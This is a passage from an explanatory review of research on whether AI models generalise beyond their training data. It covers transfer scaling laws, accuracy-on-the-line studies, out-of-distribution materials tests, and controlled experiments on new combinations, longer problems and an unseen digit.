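The formula holds only when Python is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of the data that would bring a model within 1% of its best possible loss. When Python is plentiful, the advantage of pre-training shrinks, and for small models it reverses. Their small pre-trained models never caught up with models trained on Python alone, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size could use well. The researchers call this ossification and suspect that pre-training leaves the parameters in a state from which the model adapts badly. They did not try hard to fix the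 problem by tuning.

English web text contains some Python, so a model trained on it could learn to predict Python without transferring anything from English. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models in Hernandez and colleagues' experiments predicted Python as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the English text. To test whether stray Python explained this, the researchers mixed in Python equal to another 0.3% of the text. If stray Python were the whole explanation, the effective amount should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the effect was real transfer. The check is indirect because they never measured how much Python the text already contained. Each added character was worth about 3.5 characters to a model trained from scratch, so stray Python making up less than 0.1% of the text could in principle account for the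 original result. Even then, each of those characters would be worth that much only because the model had also trained on the surrounding English.

English and Python also overlap, because programmers write comments and name their functions in English. Once a developer has fine-tuned a model on Python, a Python test is no longer outside its training data. D_T measures a saving in data, which is commercially important but only indirectly related to whether a model goes beyond its training distribution. The case without fine-tuning is more closely related. For that case, Hernandez and colleagues estimated that training on English text would help a model the size of GPT-3 as much as training on 370 million characters of Python, but they called the estimate speculative. It extrapolates their formula by a factor of 100 in model size and 100,000 in data.

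### A gap that more pre-training does not close

Hernandez and colleagues did not vary the amount of pre-training. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did so at Epoch AI, using a formula that Mikami and colleagues had proposed for images:

L(p, f) = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

L is the loss on the new material, p is the amount of pre-training, and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data. As p grows, A · p^−α shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches G · f^−β + E, where the constant G is the transfer gap.

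Barnett fine-tuned checkpoints of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on five small datasets in 750 runs. The model comes from Pythia, a family of openly published models.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Remaining loss E |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written biographies from an invented world | 2.570 | 0.538 |
| A statistics textbook | 1.305 | 1.367 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.595 | 1.373 |
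| The genome of a house cat | 0.548 | 2.677 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 1.758 |

For the biographies, β is 0.123. If f, the amount of fine-tuning data, is 1,000, which is near the top of the range Barnett tried, the loss would still be 1.10 above its minimum even with unlimited pre-training. The model would then typically give the correct next token a third of the probability it would give at the minimum loss. Halving that excess loss would take about 280 times as much fine-tuning data.

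If the gap never closed, developers could not make up for missing examples of the new material by training on more of the old. That would be a serious limit in fields where examples are scarce, such as robotics, which Barnett mentions. It would not necessarily mean that the model reasons badly, because the old material may lack facts the model needs. No amount of ordinary text, for example, would include the people and events of an invented world.

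G is also a poor measure of how far a dataset lies outside the training data. The Enron emails were in Pythia's pre-training corpus, yet their gap is more than three times that of the mathematics papers, which appeared after the corpus was complete. The margin of error for the mathematics papers' gap includes zero. The cat genome also has a small gap, although it isn't language. Barnett's explanation is that a genome has little learnable structure for a model to miss. All these values are extrapolations to infinite pre-training from a single model size. Barnett thought it plausible that larger models have smaller gaps, but did not test this.

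Other researchers found a similar floor without any fine-tuning. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, some of them mostly English and one entirely code. They then tested every model on the other datasets. The two losses of a model followed a curve of this form:

L_new ≈ K · (L_own − E_own)^κ + E_new

L_own is the loss on held-out data from the model's own training source, and E_own is the lowest value L_own could reach. E_new is the loss that would remain on the new data even if L_own fell to E_own. In Barnett's formula, G + E is the equivalent of E_new when there is no fine-tuning.

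For models trained on web pages with little or no code and tested on code, κ was above 1, meaning that each further gain on English brought a smaller gain on code. The lowest loss on code predicted for these models was also well above the loss of models trained on code directly. Multiple-choice tasks often showed the opposite pattern, with gains that grew as the model improved. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that some of these tasks resemble rare parts of the training text, which models fit only when they are larger or trained for longer. If so, the late gains come from material that was already in the training data.

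### When scores lie on one line

If κ equals 1, the curve is a straight line, and researchers have found nearly straight lines in many such comparisons. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained systems to translate English into German, with up to 512 million pairs of sentences. They tested one of their models on 14 sets of sentences from sources such as news, patents and Wikipedia. On each set the loss followed the same kind of formula:

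L(D) = a · (1/D + C)^q

D is the number of training pairs, and a, C and q are fitted constants. Most of the sets had a similar exponent q. If two sets also have a similar C, the ratio of their losses is constant, so plotting one loss against the other gives a straight line.

All 14 sets contain translations between the same two languages, so they differ only modestly. The regularity was also observed as the amount of data changed, and it may not hold as model size changes. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work in which enlarging the model improved performance very differently on tests built from sentences originally written in English and on tests built from sentences originally written in German.

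In the best-known study of such lines, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models on pictures. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods, which compare a picture with stored examples, to modern neural networks. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on held-out pictures from its training source against its accuracy on pictures from a different source. To stop the plot bending near 100%, they rescaled both axes with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, written Φ⁻¹. On that scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about 11 times as long as the step from 50% to 51%.

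| Training data | Test from elsewhere | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures of ten kinds of object | CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation of the same test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | ImageNet-V2, also a re-creation | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures from 2002 to 2013 | Pictures from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

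R² measures how well the line fits, with 1 for a perfect fit. In the first three rows, a model's score on familiar pictures almost determined its score on the new ones. Changing the type of model, its size, the length of training or the number of training pictures moved a model along the line but not off it. Scores were lower on the new pictures than on the familiar ones. A close fit means this drop is predictable, even if it is large.

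Miller and colleagues show how this could happen with a simple mathematical case. Each class is a cloud of points, and a classifier separates two clouds with a flat boundary. Suppose the new data bring the clouds closer together, to 70% of their former distance, and also push them in a random direction. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whichever direction a given classifier relies on, so the push hardly matters. What remains is

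Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ 0.7 · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

A classifier with 80% accuracy on the old data gets about 72% on the new data, one with 95% gets 88%, and one with 99% gets 95%.

The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifiers. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a direction that moves them off the line. A developer can also move a classifier off the line by training it on extra data that contain information about the shift. The third step of the inference is supposed to rule out this kind of help.

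The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data also fails in cases that nobody designed to break it. Models that all scored 95% on breast tissue images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on images from a hospital absent from training. When Miller and colleagues added noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² fell to 0.44 with ordinary random noise but was 0.93 with noise that had the same statistical structure as the pictures. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the slope, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data.

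Where the line holds, success on one test predicts success on another, which supports the fourth step of the inference. This support covers only the kind of shift that the researchers measured, and the tissue images show that it is risky to assume another shift will behave the same way. A line also makes a rising score on an outside test weaker evidence of generalisation. If improvement on familiar data would have produced the same rise, the score is not evidence of a new ability to handle unfamiliar data.

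### Effective robustness

To find something beyond ordinary improvement, researchers look for models above the line. They call the height above it effective robustness, a term that Miller and colleagues credit to earlier work by Taori's team:

effective robustness = accuracy on the outside test − accuracy that the line predicts

The prediction comes from a line fitted to models trained only on the familiar data. If the line predicts 80% accuracy for a model and the model gets 84%, its effective robustness is 4 percentage points. A larger model that scores 90% where the line predicts 90% has no effective robustness, even though it is more accurate.

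Pre-training on other pictures sometimes puts a model above the line. Miller and colleagues took models pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for each task. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite pictures, the models scored higher on both tests but stayed on the old line. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. The researchers conjecture that this is because ImageNet shows animals and scenery from more angles than a fixed camera does, whereas satellite pictures are always taken from directly above, so training on varied angles helps little with them.

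ImageNet models tested on CIFAR-10 without any fine-tuning were also above the line, and their scores on the original test and its re-creation were closer together than usual. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training that favours the original test. This makes effective robustness harder to interpret, because a model can have a high value simply because its training data were less like the original test than other models' training data were.

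The same experiment included two versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned pictures and classifies an image by matching it to written descriptions. They were slightly above the line, but below the ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues later attributed CLIP's robustness to its data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, summarise that research as finding that most changes to a model or its training made no difference on outside tests, and only more diverse data helped much.

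### Training data fix the line

Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints and plotted each one's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Then they changed one factor at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve. Model size, the length of text a model can take in and the settings of the training procedure made almost no difference, and the way the text was split into tokens made a small one.

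The data mattered more than the model's design in a direct comparison of two very different designs, Llama and Mamba. Llama is a transformer, the usual design for language models, and relates each token directly to the earlier ones. Mamba carries forward a running summary of the text. The six models below each have about 420 million parameters and had trained on about 8 billion tokens.

| Training text | Design | Loss on general text | Loss on five tasks | Loss on MMLU alone |
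|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |

Switching the model design changes the average loss on the tasks by at most 0.16. Switching the training text from C4 to FineWeb-Edu lowers that loss by 0.74 for Llama and 0.87 for Mamba, although the loss on general text stays almost the same. The models trained on the Pile predict general text best but do much worse on the tasks than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

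This is strong evidence that data determine how success on one kind of text translates into success on another. It doesn't show that FineWeb-Edu teaches a more general ability, because FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational web pages, which may be closer to MMLU's exam questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared all their text collections with all their tasks, and did not have pairs of tests known to be inside and outside the training distribution. A model's loss can also follow the curve when the model can't do the task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, one family of Mamba models never beat guessing, but its loss followed the curve just as well.

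The same doubt applies to CLIP. Web images are varied, but a large enough collection of them will also contain many that look like the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined this possibility in an earlier paper, *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?* (2024). For language models, comparing whole collections of text cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of similarity to the test, because switching collections changes both.

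The language models in these experiments were also small by current standards. The largest that Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained had 3.3 billion parameters. All the experiments involved pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning, and Hernandez and colleagues warned that transfer might behave differently after reinforcement learning.

### Materials that only looked unfamiliar

In the materials science study discussed earlier, Li and colleagues checked how similar the test items were to the training data. Their models predict a material's formation energy, the energy absorbed or released when elements combine into a compound. The data came from three databases of calculated values, with 76,000, 146,000 and about a million entries. For each test, the researchers removed a group of materials from the training data and tested the models on that group. The group was every compound containing a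 given element, every compound containing any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or every crystal with a given kind of symmetry. This produced more than 700 tests, all out-of-distribution by the usual standard.

Most of these tests turned out to be easy. R² measures the accuracy of the predictions. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. In the 146,000-entry database, a neural network that represents crystals as graphs of atoms had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the omitted elements. XGBoost, a much simpler method that combines many decision trees, did so for 68%. When the researchers omitted crystals from the training data by detailed symmetry type, the network's R² exceeded 0.95 every time.

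Good performance on a metal missing from the training data did not require a large model or a large dataset. Li and colleagues cut one database down to about 1,200 structures made from six neighbouring metals, chromium to copper, and left out one metal at a time. XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on the omitted metal, compared with 0.93 on an in-distribution test.

The explanation is that most of the models receive each element's properties, such as its place in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. A model trained on manganese and cobalt but not iron can use these properties to place iron between them. A language model in the study was instead given descriptions in which each element was just a word. It did well on familiar materials but did worst on most of the tests with an omitted element. The other models' success therefore partly reflects chemistry that people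 had built into the input. Chollet's distinction applies here because an element can be new to the system but not to its developers.

To see which test materials were really unfamiliar, Li and colleagues mapped every material by the features that the model used. They compressed the map to two dimensions and measured how densely the training data filled the area around each test material. When they left magnesium compounds out of the training data, 76% of those compounds were still in well-covered areas, but when they left out oxygen compounds, 87% were outside such areas. R² was close to 0 for the oxygen compounds outside well-covered areas and above 0.9 for the few inside.

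Other researchers had already used one of the study's tests as evidence for the benefits of scale. They trained models on materials with up to four elements, tested them on materials with five or more, and presented the models' success as an emergent ability. Li and colleagues found that 92% of the materials with five or more elements fell in areas that the training data covered well. In their own experiments, the error on these supposedly harder materials was lower than on an ordinary in-distribution test.

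The map loses information because it has only two dimensions, the researchers chose the cut-off for "well covered" themselves, and density did not perfectly match the error on individual materials. The graph network's map is also somewhat circular, because the network learned the features itself, and a material that it represents badly is likely to be both far from the others and hard to predict. XGBoost's map avoids this problem because people defined its features in advance. It still showed 93% of the test materials as well covered after the researchers had removed an entire row of the periodic table.

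### When more data did harm

As Li and colleagues added training data, error fell steadily on held-out materials of the familiar kind. Error on the omitted materials followed a different trend in the tests that the training data covered poorly.

Trained without fluorine compounds, the graph network predicted them poorly after training on 100 structures and worse after training on 100,000. Longer training had a similar effect on XGBoost, whose error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds and then rose for the rest of the run, while its error on materials like those in its training data kept falling.

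When hydrogen compounds were left out of the training data, the error on them first fell and then rose as the training set grew. In the largest database, going from 10,000 to a million training structures made this error five times as large. The errors were scattered around zero with the small training set, but with more data the network increasingly overestimated the compounds' energies, as if it were applying a rule that does not hold for hydrogen. Li and colleagues call this overfitting to the training domain and leave its cause to future work. On the materials with five or more elements, however, more data steadily reduced the error, as expected from a scaling law.

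In the smaller database, the network's estimates for oxygen compounds were too high, but their correlation with the true values was 0.9, so a chemist could still have used them to rank candidates. For hydrogen compounds, the correlation was 0.7. The models are small and specialised, and the researchers had tuned their settings for familiar materials, so the rising curves do not prove that large language models would get worse in the same way.

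This contrast matters most for the second step of the inference, that the test lies outside the training data. Leaving out magnesium and leaving out hydrogen are the same procedure, and either test would count as out-of-distribution in a published paper. Yet only the hydrogen test mostly measures performance outside the areas that the training data cover, and nobody could reliably tell this from the descriptions of the tests. A developer who reports that scores on a new kind of problem rise with scale therefore also has to show that the problems are unfamiliar in the features that the model uses. Otherwise the rise may be only the ordinary scaling law, measured on problems that the training data already cover.

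## Controlled tests of new combinations, longer problems and unseen symbols

Li and colleagues could check which materials were unfamiliar because they had all the training data. Outsiders rarely have that for a large language model, so many researchers build the data themselves:

1. They choose a task with an exact rule, so that a program can generate examples and check answers.
2. They remove one kind of example from the training data, such as a combination of operations, a range of lengths or a symbol.
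3. They train a model on the rest and confirm that it succeeds on new examples of the familiar kinds. Without this check, a later failure might only mean that the model never learned the task.
4. They test the model on the kind they removed.

Training a model from scratch establishes the second step of the inference beyond doubt, as with the misspelled words in the first section, because researchers control all the training data. When they fine-tune an existing model instead, they control only the last stage of training, and the pre-training data may contain what they left out of the fine-tuning data.

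Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Length generalisation is success on longer problems after training only on shorter ones of the same kind.

### Marcus's claim and the SCAN test

In the late 1990s the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks generalise within the space of their training examples but not beyond it. In one demonstration he trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave them odd numbers, they failed to reproduce the final 1, because training had never required a 1 in that place. On his account, networks can succeed on new combinations of familiar values, which lie within the space of the training examples, but should fail on values that training left out.

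Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, found that networks could fail even on new combinations of familiar words. In their test, SCAN, a network translates commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When the commands were split at random into training and test sets, the networks of the time translated almost every test command correctly. In another version, the training data contained "jump" by itself and many commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but never "jump twice". The networks got about 1% right on commands that combined "jump" with other words.

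Researchers later solved SCAN in more than one way. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues gave a large pretrained model 14 worked examples that split a long command into shorter ones and translated those in order. The model scored at least 99% on every version of SCAN, including one with longer action sequences. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small artificial languages in which the words kept changing meaning, so it had to work out each word's use from a few examples. It then handled the "jump" commands almost perfectly. Both results show that the original failure was not a fixed limit of neural networks. But the worked examples and the training were suited to the test, and SCAN had been public for years when Zhou and colleagues used it, so their model may have seen it in pretraining.

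### New combinations of familiar operations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, ran a similar test on models that write out their steps, a practice known as chain of thought. They trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model must write the intermediate string before the answer.

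On pairs of operations that were in the training data, the model got every problem right. The results on pairs that were not are stranger:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate steps correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| replace–move, move–replace, move–move | replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
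| replace–move | move–replace | 0% | 100% |
| move–replace | replace–move | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the model correctly turns APPLE into PPLEA but gets the second operation wrong. This is because whenever the first operation in the training data was a move, the second was a replacement, so the model could learn "after a move, replace" without learning that the second operation is a separate choice. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the model fell back on the most similar pair it had trained on.

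The last two rows show how much the result depends on the scoring. The two operations give CCYRN in either order, so a model that applies them in the familiar order reaches the right answer by the wrong steps. A tester who scored only final answers would report perfect generalisation.

The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that limits the error on a test:

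test error ≤ training error + 2B · Δ + B · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible error on one example, n is the number of training examples, and 1 − δ is the probability that the limit holds. Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. In these experiments, no test case could have occurred in training, so Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. Since the error can never exceed B, the theorem is consistent with any result from perfect success to complete failure, and the evidence for generalisation has to come from the experiments alone.

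These results support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. With two operations there are only four pairs, and training on three of them does little to make a model treat the operations as separable. The failure was also easy to fix. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on data that included the missing kind, it usually generalised quickly even if that kind made up only 0.015% of the data. This could mean that the model already had most of what it needed, but it still required examples of the kind that the test had excluded.

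*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) reports the opposite result. Ordinary networks learned to handle new combinations through increases in data and model size alone, provided that the training tasks covered the space of possible tasks well enough. Zhao and colleagues' four pairs don't meet that condition, so the two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest.

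### Routes on unseen maps

A study of route-finding supports the idea that coverage is decisive. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer from scratch to find shortest routes on maps, each a grid of places with some connections blocked. Given a start and an end, the model has to write the whole route as a list of compass directions, without writing out any reasoning first, and the answer is correct only if it is a shortest route.

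The researchers first trained the model on aimless walks through all the maps, which taught it the places and their neighbours. They then fine-tuned it on shortest routes from one map of 2,000 places and tested it on three others that shared no places with the first. It found a shortest route more than 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on routes from only 16% of the first map was enough for it to succeed 94% of the time.

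The aimless walks had already covered the test maps, but the model had never seen an example of a shortest route on them. Finding shortest routes there is still good evidence of a general procedure, because the model had no such example to recall.

Tong and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning data while keeping the total amount fixed. Training on many questions with one answer each gave 94%, while training on fewer questions with up to 32 alternative answers each gave 82%. The share of the map's places that appeared in the questions set the upper limit on performance. Once each starting place was paired with about four destinations, further pairings added little, and they sometimes did harm when few places were covered. Developers therefore gain more from covering a wide range of basic elements than from adding many variations on a few.

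### Combining mathematical skills

Mathematics offers a less artificial test. For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 problem generators covering areas such as algebra, geometry and logic puzzles. They used these to create three kinds of test, which they call exploratory (harder versions of familiar problems), compositional (problems that need two separately trained skills) and transformative (problems that need a different method). For each experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems. There is a separate dispute about how reinforcement learning affects a model's abilities.

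In one compositional experiment, the model trained separately on finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and on finding the roots of polynomials, and was then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training improved the separate skills but did not help at all with the combined problems. Most other pairings showed a small gain on combined problems, around 6 percentage points, and the two best gained 7.5 and 15.

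Sun and colleagues describe this as a failure to integrate skills that the model has mastered, but "mastered" is too strong for some of those skills. On problems about matching patterns of letters, training raised accuracy only from 6% to 22%, and a model that usually fails at one part of a combined problem will usually fail at the whole. The polynomial case is more convincing evidence of a failure to combine skills, although it also requires the idea that polynomials can have common divisors as numbers do, which neither kind of practice covered.

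### Longer problems

Tong and colleagues' model did much worse on routes longer than those in its fine-tuning data, even on the map it had trained on. To test whether this was simply because longer routes contain more chances for error, the researchers split each long route into two halves of familiar length and tested the model on each half separately.

| Result | 21 to 30 steps | 31 to 40 steps |
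|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct when tested separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, if both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |
| Whole route correct, with at least one half wrong | 8.2% | 6.1% |

The last row is a share of all routes, so the overall success rate for the longer group is 0.796 × 0.589 + 0.061, or 53.0%. In about 70% of the failures in that group, the model could solve both halves. If difficult stretches were the only problem, a model that could solve both halves would solve the whole route. Tong and colleagues conclude that the model cannot apply its procedure stably for long enough, which they call recursive instability.

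However, splitting the route also makes the task easier, because the person who splits it has to know a place on the shortest route and gives it to the model as a destination. A model given the whole route has to work out the middle itself. Some of the failures may therefore reflect poor planning over long distances rather than a loss of stability.

Zhao and colleagues found a more extreme failure in models trained only on four-letter strings. The models failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to reach four, as if that length were part of the rule.

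OMEGA's exploratory test gave a milder result. The study grades each type of problem by complexity, such as the number of sides of a polygon. After training on the two lowest levels, the 7-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 38 percentage points at those levels and 19 points on somewhat harder problems, according to *OMEGA*, a summary by Dziri (2025), one of the study's authors. At the harder level, it improved by 53 points on logic puzzles but only 8 on geometry. The gains did not extend to higher levels. On greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at level 5 was 3% both before and after training on levels 1 to 4.

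### Why length is harder, and what helps

Success at recombination depended on how well the training data covered the parts and their uses. Longer problems caused trouble in all of these experiments. A new combination of familiar operations usually has the same number of steps as the training problems, whereas several things change at once in a longer problem.

Errors compound as problems get longer, as in the ten-step problems from the dispute over emergent abilities. A model with 99% accuracy on each step solves about 90% of ten-step problems but only 67% of 40-step problems. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before producing each token, and a longer problem may need more steps that depend on one another.

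The model also needs information about the order of its tokens. Developers usually supply this through a position encoding, which may number the tokens or record the distance between them. A model trained on sequences of at most 32 tokens has never used the encoding for the 33rd. But new positions can't be the whole explanation. The aimless walks in Tong and colleagues' first training stage were much longer than the routes in the second, so their model had already processed text at later positions, yet it still failed.

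In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested position encodings most thoroughly. They trained small transformers on inputs of 8 to 32 items and tested them on inputs of up to 256. For each task, they trained all 27 combinations of three model sizes and nine position encodings five times each.

| Task | Result up to 256 items |
|---|---|
| Majority: are most of the symbols 1? | Solved |
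| One lookup: find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copy what followed it | Solved in 5 of the 27 configurations |
| Brackets: keep track of nested brackets of one kind, to any depth | Solved in one configuration, in one of its five runs |
| Two lookups in a chain | Not solved |
| Binary addition | Not solved |
| Parity: is the number of 1s odd? | Not solved, even at the training lengths |

No position encoding worked for every task. The single lookup required one based on relative distance, and models succeeded on the brackets task only without any position encoding. (A transformer without one can still get some information about order, because each token can draw only on earlier tokens.) Other researchers have enabled models to add longer numbers by designing position encodings for addition. That is a real improvement, but the researchers used their own knowledge of addition to build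 part of the solution into the model, much as the designers of the materials models built in chemistry.

Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of the 135 trained models scored above 90% at every tested length. This is a sensible test of whether training can ever produce a general procedure, but passing it does not mean that a developer would get one. Only one model succeeded on the brackets task, and all 135 may look equally good on short inputs.

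The experiments also compared seven mathematical theories of what transformers can do, and none predicted all the results. Most of these theories cover only whether some setting of the parameters would solve a task, not whether training would find it. On parity, for example, the models' accuracy on their own training data was between 49.7% and 59.1%, close to guessing, even with 65,536 training examples of just eight symbols. Changing any one symbol changes the answer, which may make the right parameters very hard to find by gradual adjustment. A model can therefore fail on longer inputs because it never learned the task at all.

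Writing out steps helps with the limit on calculation, because the model can build on each step once it is in the text. A transformer that can write enough intermediate steps can, in theory, carry out any computation. But Zhao and colleagues' models wrote out their steps and still failed on new lengths. To solve a longer problem, a model must correctly write a longer series of steps than any in its training data.

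Adding training data made the largest difference in the route experiment, but only if the added routes were the right length. When Tong and colleagues added routes of 32 or 34 steps, making up about 1% of the training data, success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little even at 12% of the data, and routes of 80 steps made performance worse. This result is useful to a developer who knows how long the real problems will be, but it isn't evidence of length generalisation, because the training data then included routes longer than 30 steps. Letting the model try ten times and keeping the shortest route also raised its scores, but they still fell as routes got longer.

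### A missing number

Lake returned to the subject in June 2026 with an experiment similar to Marcus's original one. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a model that had learned arithmetic without zero could work out what zero is. They trained models with the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 10,000 problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Every problem had two to four single-digit numbers, and zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. The test problems either contained zero, as in 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, or had zero as the answer, as in 3 − 3 = 0.

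The researchers suspected that language might help, as some psychologists think it helps children learn numbers. So they pre-trained one model on web text with mathematical symbols and digits (except in common dates and times) removed. None of the models learned to handle zero, with or without language pre-training.

Accuracy rose quickly once the training data included a few problems involving zero. With 64 of these problems, the model with language pre-training got more than 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. A model without this pre-training needed about twice as many examples to do as well. Language pre-training made the concept easier to learn, but the model still needed examples.

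The result fits Marcus's prediction, but the same researchers found that zero is not uniquely hard. They repeated the experiment, leaving out each of the other digits in turn. The model performed best with digits in the middle of the range and worst with zero and nine. In base eight, zero and seven were hardest. The model's representation of a missing middle digit was similar to those of many other digits, while its representation of a missing end digit was similar to fewer. This resembles Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that accuracy on images depended on the distance to the nearest training example, and it suggests that a model can handle a missing symbol if familiar ones surround it.

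How much a model could have inferred is also debatable. The training data contain 3 − 2 = 1 and 3 − 4 = −1 but no answer to 3 − 3, and the symbol 0 appears in answers such as 10. A person could infer from this that 3 − 3 = 0. But the data don't show that the last digit of 10 can stand alone as a number, and a model trained only to match its examples isn't penalised for ignoring that possibility. In this respect the test is close to the "new rule" case in the first section, where the training data don't determine the right answer.

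### A different method

OMEGA's transformative test leaves a method out of training instead of a symbol. In one training problem, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, and the natural way is to go through the cases one by one. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases is impractical for a general n. A shorter method is to start with the 3^n words that unlimited letters would allow and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times, since the limit rules out only those. The answer is 3^n − 3.

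After training, the model's accuracy on most of these tests was close to zero. The only clear gain was 10 percentage points, on easy variants where the old method still worked. Before this training, the model solved 70% of the transformative problems about matrix rank, and training on the standard method reduced this by 30 percentage points.

The method is missing only from the 1,000 training problems. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard technique, so the model's pre-training data very probably include it. The test therefore measures whether a model that has just practised one method will switch to another it may already know. Wen and colleagues' test with tempting wrong answers measures something similar, and neither test can show whether a model could invent a method.

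### Repeats on large pretrained models

A developer can object that most of these experiments use a small model trained on one narrow task, which has little in common with a large commercial model trained on much of the internet. Several of the studies also test a pretrained model.

| Finding in a controlled model | Test on a pretrained model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of operations and new lengths fail (Zhao and colleagues) | LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on the same artificial data | Similar trends |
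| Wide coverage helps more than many variations (Tong and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on about 1,000 problems from one category of a mathematics collection | 82% with wide coverage, 74% with more variations, 70% before fine-tuning |
| Zero fails without examples (Zeng and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, with new symbols for all digits | Also failed |
| Small models learn to judge majorities and to fetch an item from a list (Altabaa and colleagues) | Five large models, without written-out reasoning | Failed as inputs grew |

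The first three rows suggest that size alone does not remove the failures, at least up to 14 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence about the effect of more varied training data. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the larger models, the models still learned the new skill entirely from the same few artificial patterns, so the training for that skill was as narrow as before. Zeng and colleagues' new symbols had a similar effect, since they prevented the models from using what they had already learned about the ordinary 0.

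The last row is evidence against assuming that large models will succeed and fail on the same tasks as small ones. The large models failed on tasks that small transformers had learned, but succeeded at checking whether a network contains a given connection, which the small transformers had failed at.

No one has repeated the route experiment on a large model with controlled data. The closest parallel is a 2024 study, *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, which found that GPT-4 did worse at finding shortest paths as the paths got longer. Sun and colleagues found that the accuracy of four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, also fell, from near-perfect on the simplest problems to near zero on the most complex. Arithmetic errors were not the only cause. On matrix problems it got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 spent about 65% of its written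 reasoning on calculation at the lowest level of complexity and less than 40% at the highest, where it spent more on guessing the answer.

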